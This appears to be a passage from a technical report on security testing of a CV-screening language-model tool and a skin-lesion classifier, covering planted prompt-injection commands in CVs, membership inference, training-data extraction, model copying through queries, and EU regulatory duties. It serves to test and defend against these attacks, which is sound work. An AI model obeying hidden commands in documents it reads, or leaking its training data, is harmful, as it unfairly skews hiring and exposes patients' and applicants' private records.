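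The benefits of separating data from instructions are less certain. Barach puts the CV between special markers and tells the model never to follow instructions inside them. In a test with 72 manipulated CVs, this "fence" reduced successful attacks from 100% to zero without filters, while three filters without the fence still let 16.7% through. But Barach used a simulated screener that always follows commands outside the fence and never follows commands inside it, which guarantees the zero. Barach acknowledges that the fence will work only partially on a real model. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat Spotlighting, a similar defence, on a real model.

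A fence takes almost no effort to add, so the seller should use one, but shouldn't rely on it to meet the pass mark. Even with perfect separation, the model might still give an applicant credit for praise or invented skills, because it would correctly treat them as part of the CV.

Filters that look for signs of hidden text suit CVs better than filters that look for suspicious wording. Zhang and colleagues tried three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs, largely because most hidden text consists of ordinary skills and job requirements. The third found 87% but also flagged more than 9,000 honest applicants.

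The researchers' own detectors look for differences between what a person sees and what the software extracts. The cheaper one checks font size, colour and contrast, then uses a language model to assess whether the hidden passage looks deliberate. About 86% of the CVs it flagged contained real manipulation, and the others had harmless oddities such as watermark fragments. At that rate, a tool that processed a million CVs and rejected every flagged one would turn away about 1,400 people who had done nothing wrong. Barach recommends sending flagged CVs to a person, which seems clearly better. Meanwhile, the tool can remove the hidden text and score the rest.

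Applicants can avoid such a filter by leaving the command visible. The only attacks that Barach's detector missed were visible commands that had been reworded. A recruiter might notice a visible command, but both the recruiter and the filter could miss one in small or pale print.

The seller can also limit the model to extracting facts, such as years of experience and licences, and use ordinary code to calculate the score. General praise would then have no field to go into, though invented experience would still count until somebody checked it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many commands are already lost when screening software divides CVs into fields, but they did not test this.

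Human review catches obviously unsuitable applicants. It is weaker when the applicants are similar, because the recruiter has no reason to question the order. Review also doesn't automatically help an applicant whom a manipulated CV has pushed off the shortlist, from tenth place to eleventh, so the tool should move the next applicant up whenever a recruiter removes someone.

### Testing the limits with a fooled model

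If every attack fails, testers may not know whether the model resisted them or the other defences stopped them. This matters because the next version of the model may be easier to fool. Testers can find out by temporarily replacing the model with a short program that returns whatever an attacker would want, while keeping the rest of the tool the same.

| Limit under test | What the replacement program does | Result that passes |
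|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Requests an email, a stored CV and a change to a rival's score | The tool refuses all three |
| Required qualifications | Gives full marks to an applicant without a compulsory licence | The applicant stays off the shortlist |
| Checks on extracted facts | Reports 20 years' experience for a CV that shows two | The tool flags the difference |
| Human review | Puts clearly unsuitable applicants in the top ten | Recruiters remove them, and the next applicants move up |

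The first three tests need no attack text. They usually need only a few runs, because ordinary code gives the same result each time. Recruiters' decisions vary, so the last test needs many shortlists. Some shortlists should contain no manipulated CVs, to show how often recruiters wrongly remove suitable people. If the tool also shows a written explanation for each score, the replacement program should supply a convincing one, since a real model that has followed a hidden command might do the same.

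This method can't test the fence, which works only by influencing the real model. It also can't measure how often attackers will fool that model, so the seller still needs the test with matched CVs. Even if every check in the table works as intended, an applicant with the right licence and plausible experience will still reach the top ten if a fooled model gives them full marks.

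## Testing for leaked training data and copied models

Besides manipulating results, attackers may try to find out whose photographs trained the lesion classifier, recover passages from old job applications, or copy a model without paying to develop it. A provider that tests for leaked training data has an advantage over these attackers because it knows which records went into training and can check every guess.

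### Membership inference

In a membership inference test, the tester takes a record and tries to tell from the model's output whether the record was in the training data. A real attacker must already have a copy of the record. For instance, an insurer with a photograph of someone's mole might learn that the person had been a patient at the cancer clinic that supplied the training data.

Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so the simplest attack flags any photograph whose loss is below a fixed limit as a training example. But the loss is also low on easy photographs from outside the training data, so many of the flags are wrong.

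Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, avoided this problem by judging each record separately. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, works like this for one photograph:

1. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the photograph and half without it.
2. For each reference model, the tester notes the probability $p$ of the correct answer and converts it to $\phi = \log(p/(1-p))$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
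3. The tester fits one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the photograph and another to the scores of the rest.
4. The tester calculates the same score for the real model and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

Suppose the reference models trained with the photograph score 4 on average and those trained without it score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The real model gives the correct answer a probability of 97%, a score of about 3.5. The ratio is then $e^3$, so this score is about 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data as if it was not. For an easy photograph on which both groups average 4, the same 97% would give a ratio of 1, which is not evidence either way.

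Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most of their experiments. Their small image models took six minutes each, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. The tester needs only one set of models for all the records, because each record can be in the training data of half the models. A lesion classifier would take longer to train, but the maker already has the data and the software.

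### Why average accuracy hides harm

Suppose a tester tries an attack on 10,000 patient photographs from the training data (members) and 10,000 others (non-members). The attack flags 200 members and 10 non-members, so it detects only 2% of the members. It classifies 200 members and 9,990 non-members correctly, which gives an accuracy of 51%, barely better than chance. Yet about 95% of the flagged photographs (200 of 210) did come from the training data. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that an attacker can identify 200 patients' photographs as training data with few false positives.

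Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many members an attack detects when its false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) is very low. Their results for one type of image classifier show how misleading the average can be.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Attack by Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
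| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

A tester needs many non-members to measure such low false-positive rates. With 500 held-back photographs, a rate of 0.1% would equal half a false flag. Even the 10 false flags in the example could plausibly have been as few as 5 or as many as 18 in another sample, which would put the share of members among the flagged photographs anywhere from about 92% to 98%.

The 95% also depends on members making up half of the records. If $\pi$ is the share of members among the people an attacker checks, the share of correct flags is

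$$\frac{\pi\cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the detection rate (2%) and FPR the false-positive rate (0.1%). It falls to 69% if one person in ten is a member and to 17% if one in a hundred is.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, partly for this reason, that earlier studies overstated the danger. They gave LiRA the usual 256 reference models but attacked models trained with ordinary safeguards against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). Those safeguards weakened the attack considerably, and starting from a pre-trained network, as the device maker did, weakened it further. The records LiRA flagged also varied a lot when the researchers retrained the models. The study used standard image collections and shopping records, so a maker can't assume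 the same result for medical photographs.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that tests of privacy defences use weak attacks and overlook the records most at risk. The two arguments are compatible, because an attacker who checks random people will often be wrong, but a patient with a very unusual mole may still be easy to identify. To protect such patients too, the maker should include its most unusual photographs in the test and report their results separately. During development, it can divide the average loss on new photographs by the average loss on training photographs, which takes less computation than LiRA. Jebreel and Sánchez found that this ratio closely tracks LiRA's success, so a high ratio is a warning of leakage.

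### Memorised text and reconstructed images

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They checked 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were, including some that contained people's names and contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports an attack on ChatGPT. The researchers told it to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually produced other text, including passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 of these passages for about $200 in fees. Both models are old and the trick may no longer work, but a cost that low would probably deter few attackers.

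If the seller of the CV tool fine-tuned its model on past applications, the tester can give the model the first half of a CV from the training data and check whether it reproduces the second half. The tester should do the same with CVs that were not in the training data, because any model can complete stock phrases such as "references available on request".

A more precise test starts before fine-tuning. The tester adds invented applicants to the data, each with a random six-digit reference number, and after training ranks all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. The true number would rank first by chance only once in a million times. Some invented applicants should appear once and others ten times, since models memorise repeated text more easily. The seller has to plan this test early, because the tester can't add the records once training has finished.

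The lesion classifier outputs only a probability, so it can't reproduce a photograph. An attacker can search for an image that the model gives a high probability of belonging to a class, as Fredrikson and colleagues did in 2015 with a face-recognition model. They obtained recognisable faces because each class was one person. The class "melanoma" covers thousands of patients, so the same search would probably produce an image that resembles none of their photographs. An attacker who has the model's parameters may be able to recover more. Haim and colleagues (2022) recovered training images from the parameters of small two-class networks trained on about 500 pictures. A commercial classifier is much larger and learns from far more photographs, so its maker needs this test mainly if outsiders can obtain the parameters.

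### Copying a model through queries

To copy a model, an attacker sends it inputs, records the outputs and trains an imitation on them. Some simple models don't even require training. A logistic regression, a common type of credit-scoring model, calculates

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

Each query gives the attacker one equation in the unknown weights $w_i$ and constant $b$. A model with 20 numerical inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough if the model returns exact probabilities.

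In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted on commercial services. Copying a decision tree trained on German credit data took them 1,150 queries and less than 11 minutes. Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports recovering the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, but that layer is a small part of each model and useless without the rest.

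The tester should measure both the copy's accuracy and how often it agrees with the original. If the lesion classifier and its copy each classify 90% of photographs correctly, they could still disagree on up to 20%. A rival who wants to sell the copy cares about its accuracy, while someone using it to prepare an evasion attack needs it to agree with the original.

### Accusations of large-scale copying in 2026

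In 2026, American AI developers accused Chinese competitors of copying their language models on a very large scale. The alleged method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them. A competitor that does this acquires some of the model's abilities but not its parameters.

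Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own claims. OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a committee of the US Congress, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* reports that Google DeepMind also reported theft but did not say who was responsible, and that the three companies Anthropic named did not respond publicly at the time.

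In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
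| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals don't measure how much each company copied. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's replies, and that Zhipu used Claude to grade other models' answers. The totals depend, too, on which accounts Anthropic attributes to each company. In June it had put Alibaba's total since April at 28.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

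Anthropic competes with these companies and cites their alleged copying as an argument for US export controls on chips, so it has an interest in a high count. The US government supports the general accusation. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September. According to MeriTalk, it names six Chinese companies and describes copying since at least late 2024. China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In an interview for Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's technology. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

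If Anthropic's claims are even roughly right, a limit on queries per account offers little protection. At the peak, Alibaba allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, which a busy business customer might also reach. A provider that relies on query limits should therefore test them with many accounts at once.

### Using a copy to prepare an evasion attack

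An attacker who has a copy of the lesion classifier can use it as the substitute model in a black-box attack. The search for an image that fools the classifier then runs on the attacker's own computer, so the device maker can't detect it by looking for unusual queries.

Papernot and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2017 on a commercial service that classified handwritten digits. They trained a substitute model with about 6,400 queries, and 84% of the adversarial examples they prepared on it also fooled the original. If a direct black-box attack takes 1,000 queries per image, a copy that takes 6,400 queries to train reduces the total from the seventh image onwards, provided that a similar share of the images fool the original. Images of digits are much simpler than images of skin, so the device maker has to measure on its own product what share of the images that fool the copy also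 fool the device, and it should report the result.

The maker can run the test twice, once with a display that shows the probability and once with a display that shows only "refer" or "do not refer", to find out how many more queries an attacker needs with the simpler display.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure $M$ has this property at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

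$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

Practical versions add a very small constant to the right-hand side. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

The guarantee means that no membership inference attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, can have a detection rate more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate. An attack that detects 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a ratio of 20, so it is impossible if $\varepsilon$ is below about 3. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack that wrongly flagged 10 of 10,000 non-members could flag at most about 27 of 10,000 members, compared with 200 in the example. If a tester's attack clearly exceeds the limit, the developer has made a mistake in the software or the calculation.

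Jebreel and Sánchez write that differential privacy inevitably makes models less useful and adds substantial computation. De and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8$, whereas ordinary training easily exceeds 90%. At that $\varepsilon$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is almost 3,000, so the guarantee rules out nothing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although the real leakage may be small. They did much better starting from a network pre-trained on a huge image collection, reaching 83.8% on ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The guarantee then covered only the later training data, which for the lesion device would be the patients' photographs.

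Capping the influence of unusual records also tends to reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019, so the maker would have to check whether the device misses more melanomas on dark skin. The guarantee applies to a single record, so a patient with five photographs in the training data has weaker protection, with a factor of up to $e^{5\varepsilon}$. The guarantee does not protect against copying of the model.

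### Leaks from the parts around the model

Software around the model can undo such a guarantee. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* identifies leaks from several components, including deduplication, which removes similar records before training. Suppose an attacker adds ten photographs to a public collection, each similar to a patient's photograph but not to the others. If the patient's photograph is in the collection, the software treats all eleven as one group and keeps only one. Otherwise it keeps all ten. The attacker only needs to find out whether the model learned from the ten photographs, which is easier than detecting one.

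The patient's record has now affected what happened to ten other records, so the guarantee for a single record no longer applies. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor could rise from 2.7 to as much as $e^{11}$, or about 60,000.

Output filters can leak even more, because a filter that blocks replies copied from the training data allows near-perfect membership inference. The vocabulary that a language model uses to split text into pieces can also reveal rare words if the developer built it from private documents. Testers therefore have to repeat the membership test on the complete product and record blocked replies and error messages as well as ordinary outputs.

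### Tests for the two example systems

The CV tool needs fewer of these tests if its seller uses the language model as supplied, because no applicant's CV is then in training data the seller controls. If the seller fine-tunes the model on old applications, those CVs become training data and the tool needs more of the tests.

| Test | Skin-lesion device | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Yes, with unusual photographs reported separately | After fine-tuning on applications |
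| Memorised text | Does not apply | After fine-tuning, with invented applicants in the data |
| Image reconstruction | If outsiders can obtain the parameters | Does not apply |
| Copying through queries | Yes, including evasion attacks prepared on the copy | From an employer's account, since applicants don't see scores |
| Extraction of hidden instructions | Does not apply | Yes, if the tool shows written explanations |
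| Leaks from other components | Deduplication of the photographs | Output filters and error messages |

Someone who buys a second-hand lesion device might also read the classifier's parameters from its memory, without sending any queries. CEN-CENELEC describe confidentiality attacks as exploiting outputs, responses or interfaces, so this theft probably falls under conventional cybersecurity, which their draft leaves to other standards. The maker still has to test for it, because an attacker who has the parameters already has the model and doesn't need to build a copy.

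## Attack testing after the system is on the market

Once the maker has sold some devices, outsiders can read the lesion classifier's parameters out of a second-hand one and practise white-box attacks for as long as they like. The testers may have assumed before the sale that this was impossible. Most products change after they are sold, but attack-test results can go out of date in this way even if the product stays the same.

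### Why old results expire

Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated had stopped nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests. Nasr and colleagues used better attacks against the same defences. Broadband Breakfast's *EU Cyber Resilience Will Reshape Global Product Security Standards* (2026) reports that Hans De Vries of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sees a similar problem with cyberattacks in general, because threats now change faster than certification and detection frameworks can respond.

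Attackers also learn from using the product. One applicant who gets an interview can't tell whether a hidden line in the application helped, but members of an online group can compare their results. If 10% of 500 members without the line get interviews and 14% of 500 similar members with it do, the difference is about twice its standard error, which is enough for the trick to spread.

Earlier robustness results can also become unrepresentative when a system has new data, a new model or new conditions of use, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after sale. They think this may work for many conventional systems but not for agents. The CV tool is a conventional system in this sense until its seller lets it email applicants and book interviews. After that, a planted command could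 affect the emails and bookings as well as the ranking.

### Keeping old attacks

The provider should keep every attack that has worked on the product and rerun the collection before each release. Software developers call this a regression set. It catches updates that accidentally undo a fix, such as a new PDF reader that passes on white text again.

The product may pass the attack test only because its developers fixed the particular attacks in the set. The provider can check this by hiding half of the attacks from the developers. Suppose a new filter blocks 98 of the 100 attacks they worked with, but only 61 of the 100 they never saw. The filter has mostly learned particular wordings, and 61% is the better guide to how well it will block attacks from applicants. Once the developers have seen the hidden attacks, the tester needs new ones.

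The maker of the lesion classifier should store the attack method as well as the altered images. PGD alters each image to fool a classifier with one particular set of parameters, so a retrained classifier may classify all the stored images correctly and still fail as often as before when the tester runs PGD on the new parameters.

### Events that trigger a retest

The draft standard prEN 18282 has a heading on life cycle triggers, but the provider needs a list for its own product.

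| Event | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or updates the language model | Old attacks, a new search and a full count |
| The seller edits the scoring instructions | Old attacks and a count with the strongest one |
| The seller changes the PDF reader or text filter | Harmless code words in every way in, then old attacks |
| The CV tool starts to open applicants' websites | A new threat model, a new search and a full count |
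| The device maker retrains the classifier | A new white-box search, then marks on the finished device |
| The device gets a new camera | Marks on the finished device |
| Somebody publishes an attack on a similar product | The same attack, adapted to this product |

The list is useful only if somebody notices when an event on it happens. A supplier might update a language model without changing its name. The seller can ask for a fixed version and also run the same 50 invented CVs through the tool every night. If the scores move more than they usually do, something has changed. A few of the 50 CVs should contain planted commands, because an update might affect only how the model handles those.

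Small changes can also add up. Five edits to the scoring instructions may each look too minor to justify a new search, even though together they weaken the tool. A full test after a set number of releases would catch this.

### New attacks at fixed intervals

Suppose a working trick appears at a random moment, the provider tests every $T$ months, and each test has a chance $q$ of finding the trick. On average, the trick then goes unnoticed for

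$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-q}{q} = T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

months. The first term is the average wait for the next test, and the second adds $T$ months for each test that misses the trick. A thorough test every three months with a 50% chance of success leaves the trick unnoticed for 4.5 months. So does a superficial monthly test with a 20% chance.

The formula assumes that each test is independent of the others. In practice, a tester who fails to find an attack in March will probably fail to find it in June for the same reason, so the provider should change testers from time to time.

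Frequent tests also produce false alarms. Under the plan for the CV tool, even a good tool has about an 8% chance of failing each count, so with four counts a year it has a more than one-in-four chance of failing at least once. The provider should decide in advance how to respond to a failure. It could, for instance, test more CVs and add the results to those from the first batch.

### Watching live traffic

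Monitoring can detect attacks that no tester thought of. The CV tool can flag text that the software extracts but a reader can't see, the same odd sentence in many CVs, or a score that the applicant's qualifications don't explain. If the lesion device keeps its photographs, the maker can look for long series of nearly identical ones, which might come from someone searching for a mark that works.

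The attacks that matter most are the hardest to spot, because a CV that has successfully manipulated the tool's ranking looks like a strong CV. The seller can therefore ask employers to have somebody read a random sample of top-ten CVs in full. If the reader finds no commands in 1,000 of them, the share of top-ten CVs with a command that a reader would recognise is probably below 0.3%. If a pen mark causes the lesion device to miss a melanoma, the error may come to light only when the patient returns months later, after the mark has washed off.

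The employer usually holds the data that the seller needs. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to monitor the tool and to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If nobody notices an attack for a year, the logs of it may already have been deleted, unless the contract requires longer storage and data protection law allows it.

### Monitoring and correction under the AI Act

The current text of *Article 72* on the European Commission's website requires providers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime. They must be able to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include resistance to attack. The article doesn't mention attack tests, but a provider that never retests would struggle to make this evaluation, because ordinary performance data would probably not show that the CV tool has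 become easier to fool.

Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The plan is the natural place for the retest schedule. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced a planned compulsory template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The device maker may include these elements in the monitoring plan it already has under device law.

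Under *Article 20*, as published by the European Commission, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities and any notified body that issued a certificate. Owotogbe and colleagues note that fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

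A failed retest can give the provider reason to think that its system doesn't comply. If the provider justified a 1% limit before sale and now measures 5%, it can hardly claim that the system's resistance is still appropriate. Avoiding retests because of this legal risk is a poor strategy under Article 72, which requires the provider to evaluate continued compliance, because it can't do so if it avoids the evidence.

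The 2026 amendments postponed Article 20 along with the other high-risk duties. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original start date of 2 August 2026, but they probably have little practical effect yet because the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed.

### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning one that affects people in several member states.

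Most successful attacks on the CV tool would probably not qualify. An applicant who cheats their way into the top ten treats a rival unfairly but doesn't normally breach discrimination law. An attack that extracted hundreds of applicants' health details would be more likely to qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a manipulated photograph led to a missed melanoma and the patient died, the maker would report the death under device law, which has its own deadlines.

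After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. It should therefore save a copy of the affected version before repairing anything. The seller of the CV tool can't copy a rented language model, so it needs the developer to keep the old version available for a while. Their written agreement should cover this.

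The Commission had to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and no final version seems to have followed.

### When a change needs a new conformity assessment

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. For example, using the CV tool to decide whom to dismiss would alter its intended purpose, while changing the colour of its upload button would affect neither its purpose nor its compliance.

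Most security changes are harder to classify. A recital gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, and a new language model could easily have a larger effect on the CV tool than either. But the definition of substantial modification doesn't settle whether an improvement "affects" compliance. If improvements counted, every effective security fix the provider hadn't planned would require a new assessment, which would discourage fixes. It seems more sensible to ask whether the old evidence still supports the claim that the system complies. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

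Providers can avoid much of the uncertainty by planning for changes in the first assessment. The seller could state there that it expects to replace the language model about once a year, and list the tests each new model must pass. A replacement that passes them is then a planned change. Article 43(4) expressly allows this approach for systems that keep learning after sale.

Most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply are exempt from them unless their design undergoes a "significant" change. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that even new units of such a system stay exempt as long as its design stays the same. This gives the seller of an older CV tool a reason to put off a major security redesign, which could end the exemption.

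### Vulnerability reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products that were already on the market. The act's main duties start in December 2027, although Broadband Breakfast describes the whole act as taking effect in September 2026. The act doesn't apply to the lesion device, and it probably applies to the CV tool only if employers install it as a program.

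| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think the system doesn't comply | Immediate correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | 15 days as a rule, 10 after a death, 2 in the cases described above |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | An actively exploited vulnerability | Early warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available |

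An adversarial example is an input, so it is the means of attack. The vulnerability, if there is one, is the model's tendency to fail on such inputs. The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and "susceptibility" describes this tendency well.

The AI Act's wording is less consistent. In recital 76 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), lawmakers first write of attackers "exploiting the system's vulnerabilities", then list adversarial attacks on trained models separately from attacks that exploit vulnerabilities in digital assets or infrastructure. The first phrase is broad enough to cover both kinds of attack, although someone could argue from the list that a model's weakness is not a vulnerability.

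Security specialists already treat such weaknesses as vulnerabilities. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, has entries for EchoLeak and for the copied Proofpoint email filter. In 2020, the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles vulnerability reports, published a note stating that classifiers trained by gradient descent are generally vulnerable to misclassification attacks.

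If a language model's general susceptibility to prompt injection counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, the act's rule against selling products with such vulnerabilities could block almost every product that uses a language model to read outside text. A narrower, workable reading would cover a specific route that works under real conditions, such as a command in pale grey text that reaches the model and raises the score.

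The reporting duty also applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A trick that only the seller's testers have used doesn't qualify. A real applicant's CV might qualify if it contained a command that demonstrably changed the ranking, but the act doesn't define "malicious actor", and an authority could hesitate to call the applicant one.

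### Bug bounties and protection for researchers

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Many programmes were designed for ordinary software faults. When OpenAI launched its programme in April 2023, for example, it excluded problems with the content of the model's responses. A seller that wants reports about planted commands therefore has to state that its programme covers them.

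The seller of the CV tool could offer a test account with invented vacancies and a bounty for any command that lifts a weak CV into the top ten in, say, eight of ten runs. Requiring repeated success excludes lucky results. A bounty doesn't produce an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. If nobody claims it, the tool may be secure, or the reward may be too small to attract anyone.

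From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a policy for handling vulnerability reports from outsiders and to publish a contact address, but it won't require them to pay for reports. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't require such a policy or a contact address.

Researchers who test a product without permission may break the company's terms of use or national laws against unauthorised access to computers. Belgium has protected good-faith researchers since 2023 if they meet certain conditions, including prompt reporting, but the rules differ between EU countries. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The seller could make the same promise, but it wouldn't bind the language model's developer, whose terms may also forbid the attack.

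The AI Act gives outsiders less help. Anyone with grounds to believe that a provider has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. EU whistleblower protection applies to people who learn of a breach through their work, such as the seller's own testers, so an independent researcher who does not work with the seller is unlikely to qualify.

### Shared incident databases

The seller can add attacks on other companies' products to its own regression set if it learns of them. MITRE ATLAS, a public collection run by a US non-profit, describes attacks on machine-learning systems step by step. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects incidents from news reports, so it misses attacks that no journalist covered, and its counts are weak evidence of how common attacks are. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU wants its serious-incident reports to fit with the OECD's work.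 Broadband Breakfast reports that ENISA is also aligning a new European vulnerability database with US processes.

Many of the most useful cases will probably stay out of official reports. A trick that distorts hiring but doesn't breach fundamental rights is not a serious incident, and the seller of a browser-based tool may have no duty to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act. Sellers of hiring tools could share such tricks in a private group, since publishing them would also help applicants who want to cheat.

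### Tests by market surveillance authorities

A market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to test the CV tool. Article 74 gives these authorities access to the provider's documentation and data, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient. General EU product law also lets them buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An authority could open an account in an invented employer's name and submit its own CVs.

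An authority would need few attempts to challenge a seller's claim about how often attacks succeed. If the seller claims a success rate below 1%, three independent successes in 50 attempts would be strong evidence against the claim, because a true rate of exactly 1% would produce at least three only about 1.4% of the time. Proving the claim true would take hundreds of attempts. But the authority's attack has to match the seller's definition of the attacker, or the seller can say that the two tests measured different things.

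A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can ask the authority to organise a technical test if the documents don't show whether someone's rights have been infringed. If the authority finds that the system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline is normally 15 working days or less.

The Commission's AI Office has these powers when the same company developed both a hiring tool and its language model. The European Parliament and Council also allowed the office to appoint outside experts and to order the company to provide access to the system and explain it. It is less certain that national authorities will have enough skilled staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to supply the expertise needed to supervise AI agents, and that occasional checks are a poor way to oversee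 them. The CV tool is simpler to test than an agent, but the same authorities will have to supervise both.

### Weaknesses without a patch

Suppose the device maker discovers that a short pen line makes the lesion classifier miss melanomas, and that no software update will fix this soon. The maker has several options and can combine them.

The maker can restrict use by telling clinics to clean the skin first and not to use the device where ink remains. This takes effect quickly but depends on nurses reading the notice. The maker can also add a check, for example software that detects ink and refers the patient to a dermatologist whatever the classifier's score. An attacker may then look for a line that fools both the classifier and the ink detector, so the maker has to test them together. Retraining with photographs of ink-marked skin addresses the cause more directly, but takes months and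 may reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The last option is to withdraw the device, which can also harm patients. In an invented example, the device detects 92% of melanomas in ordinary photographs and none in manipulated ones, while nurses without the device detect 80% of both. If $a$ is the share of manipulated melanoma photographs, the device still finds more melanomas as long as

$$0.92(1-a) > 0.80, \quad\text{or}\quad a < 13\%.$$

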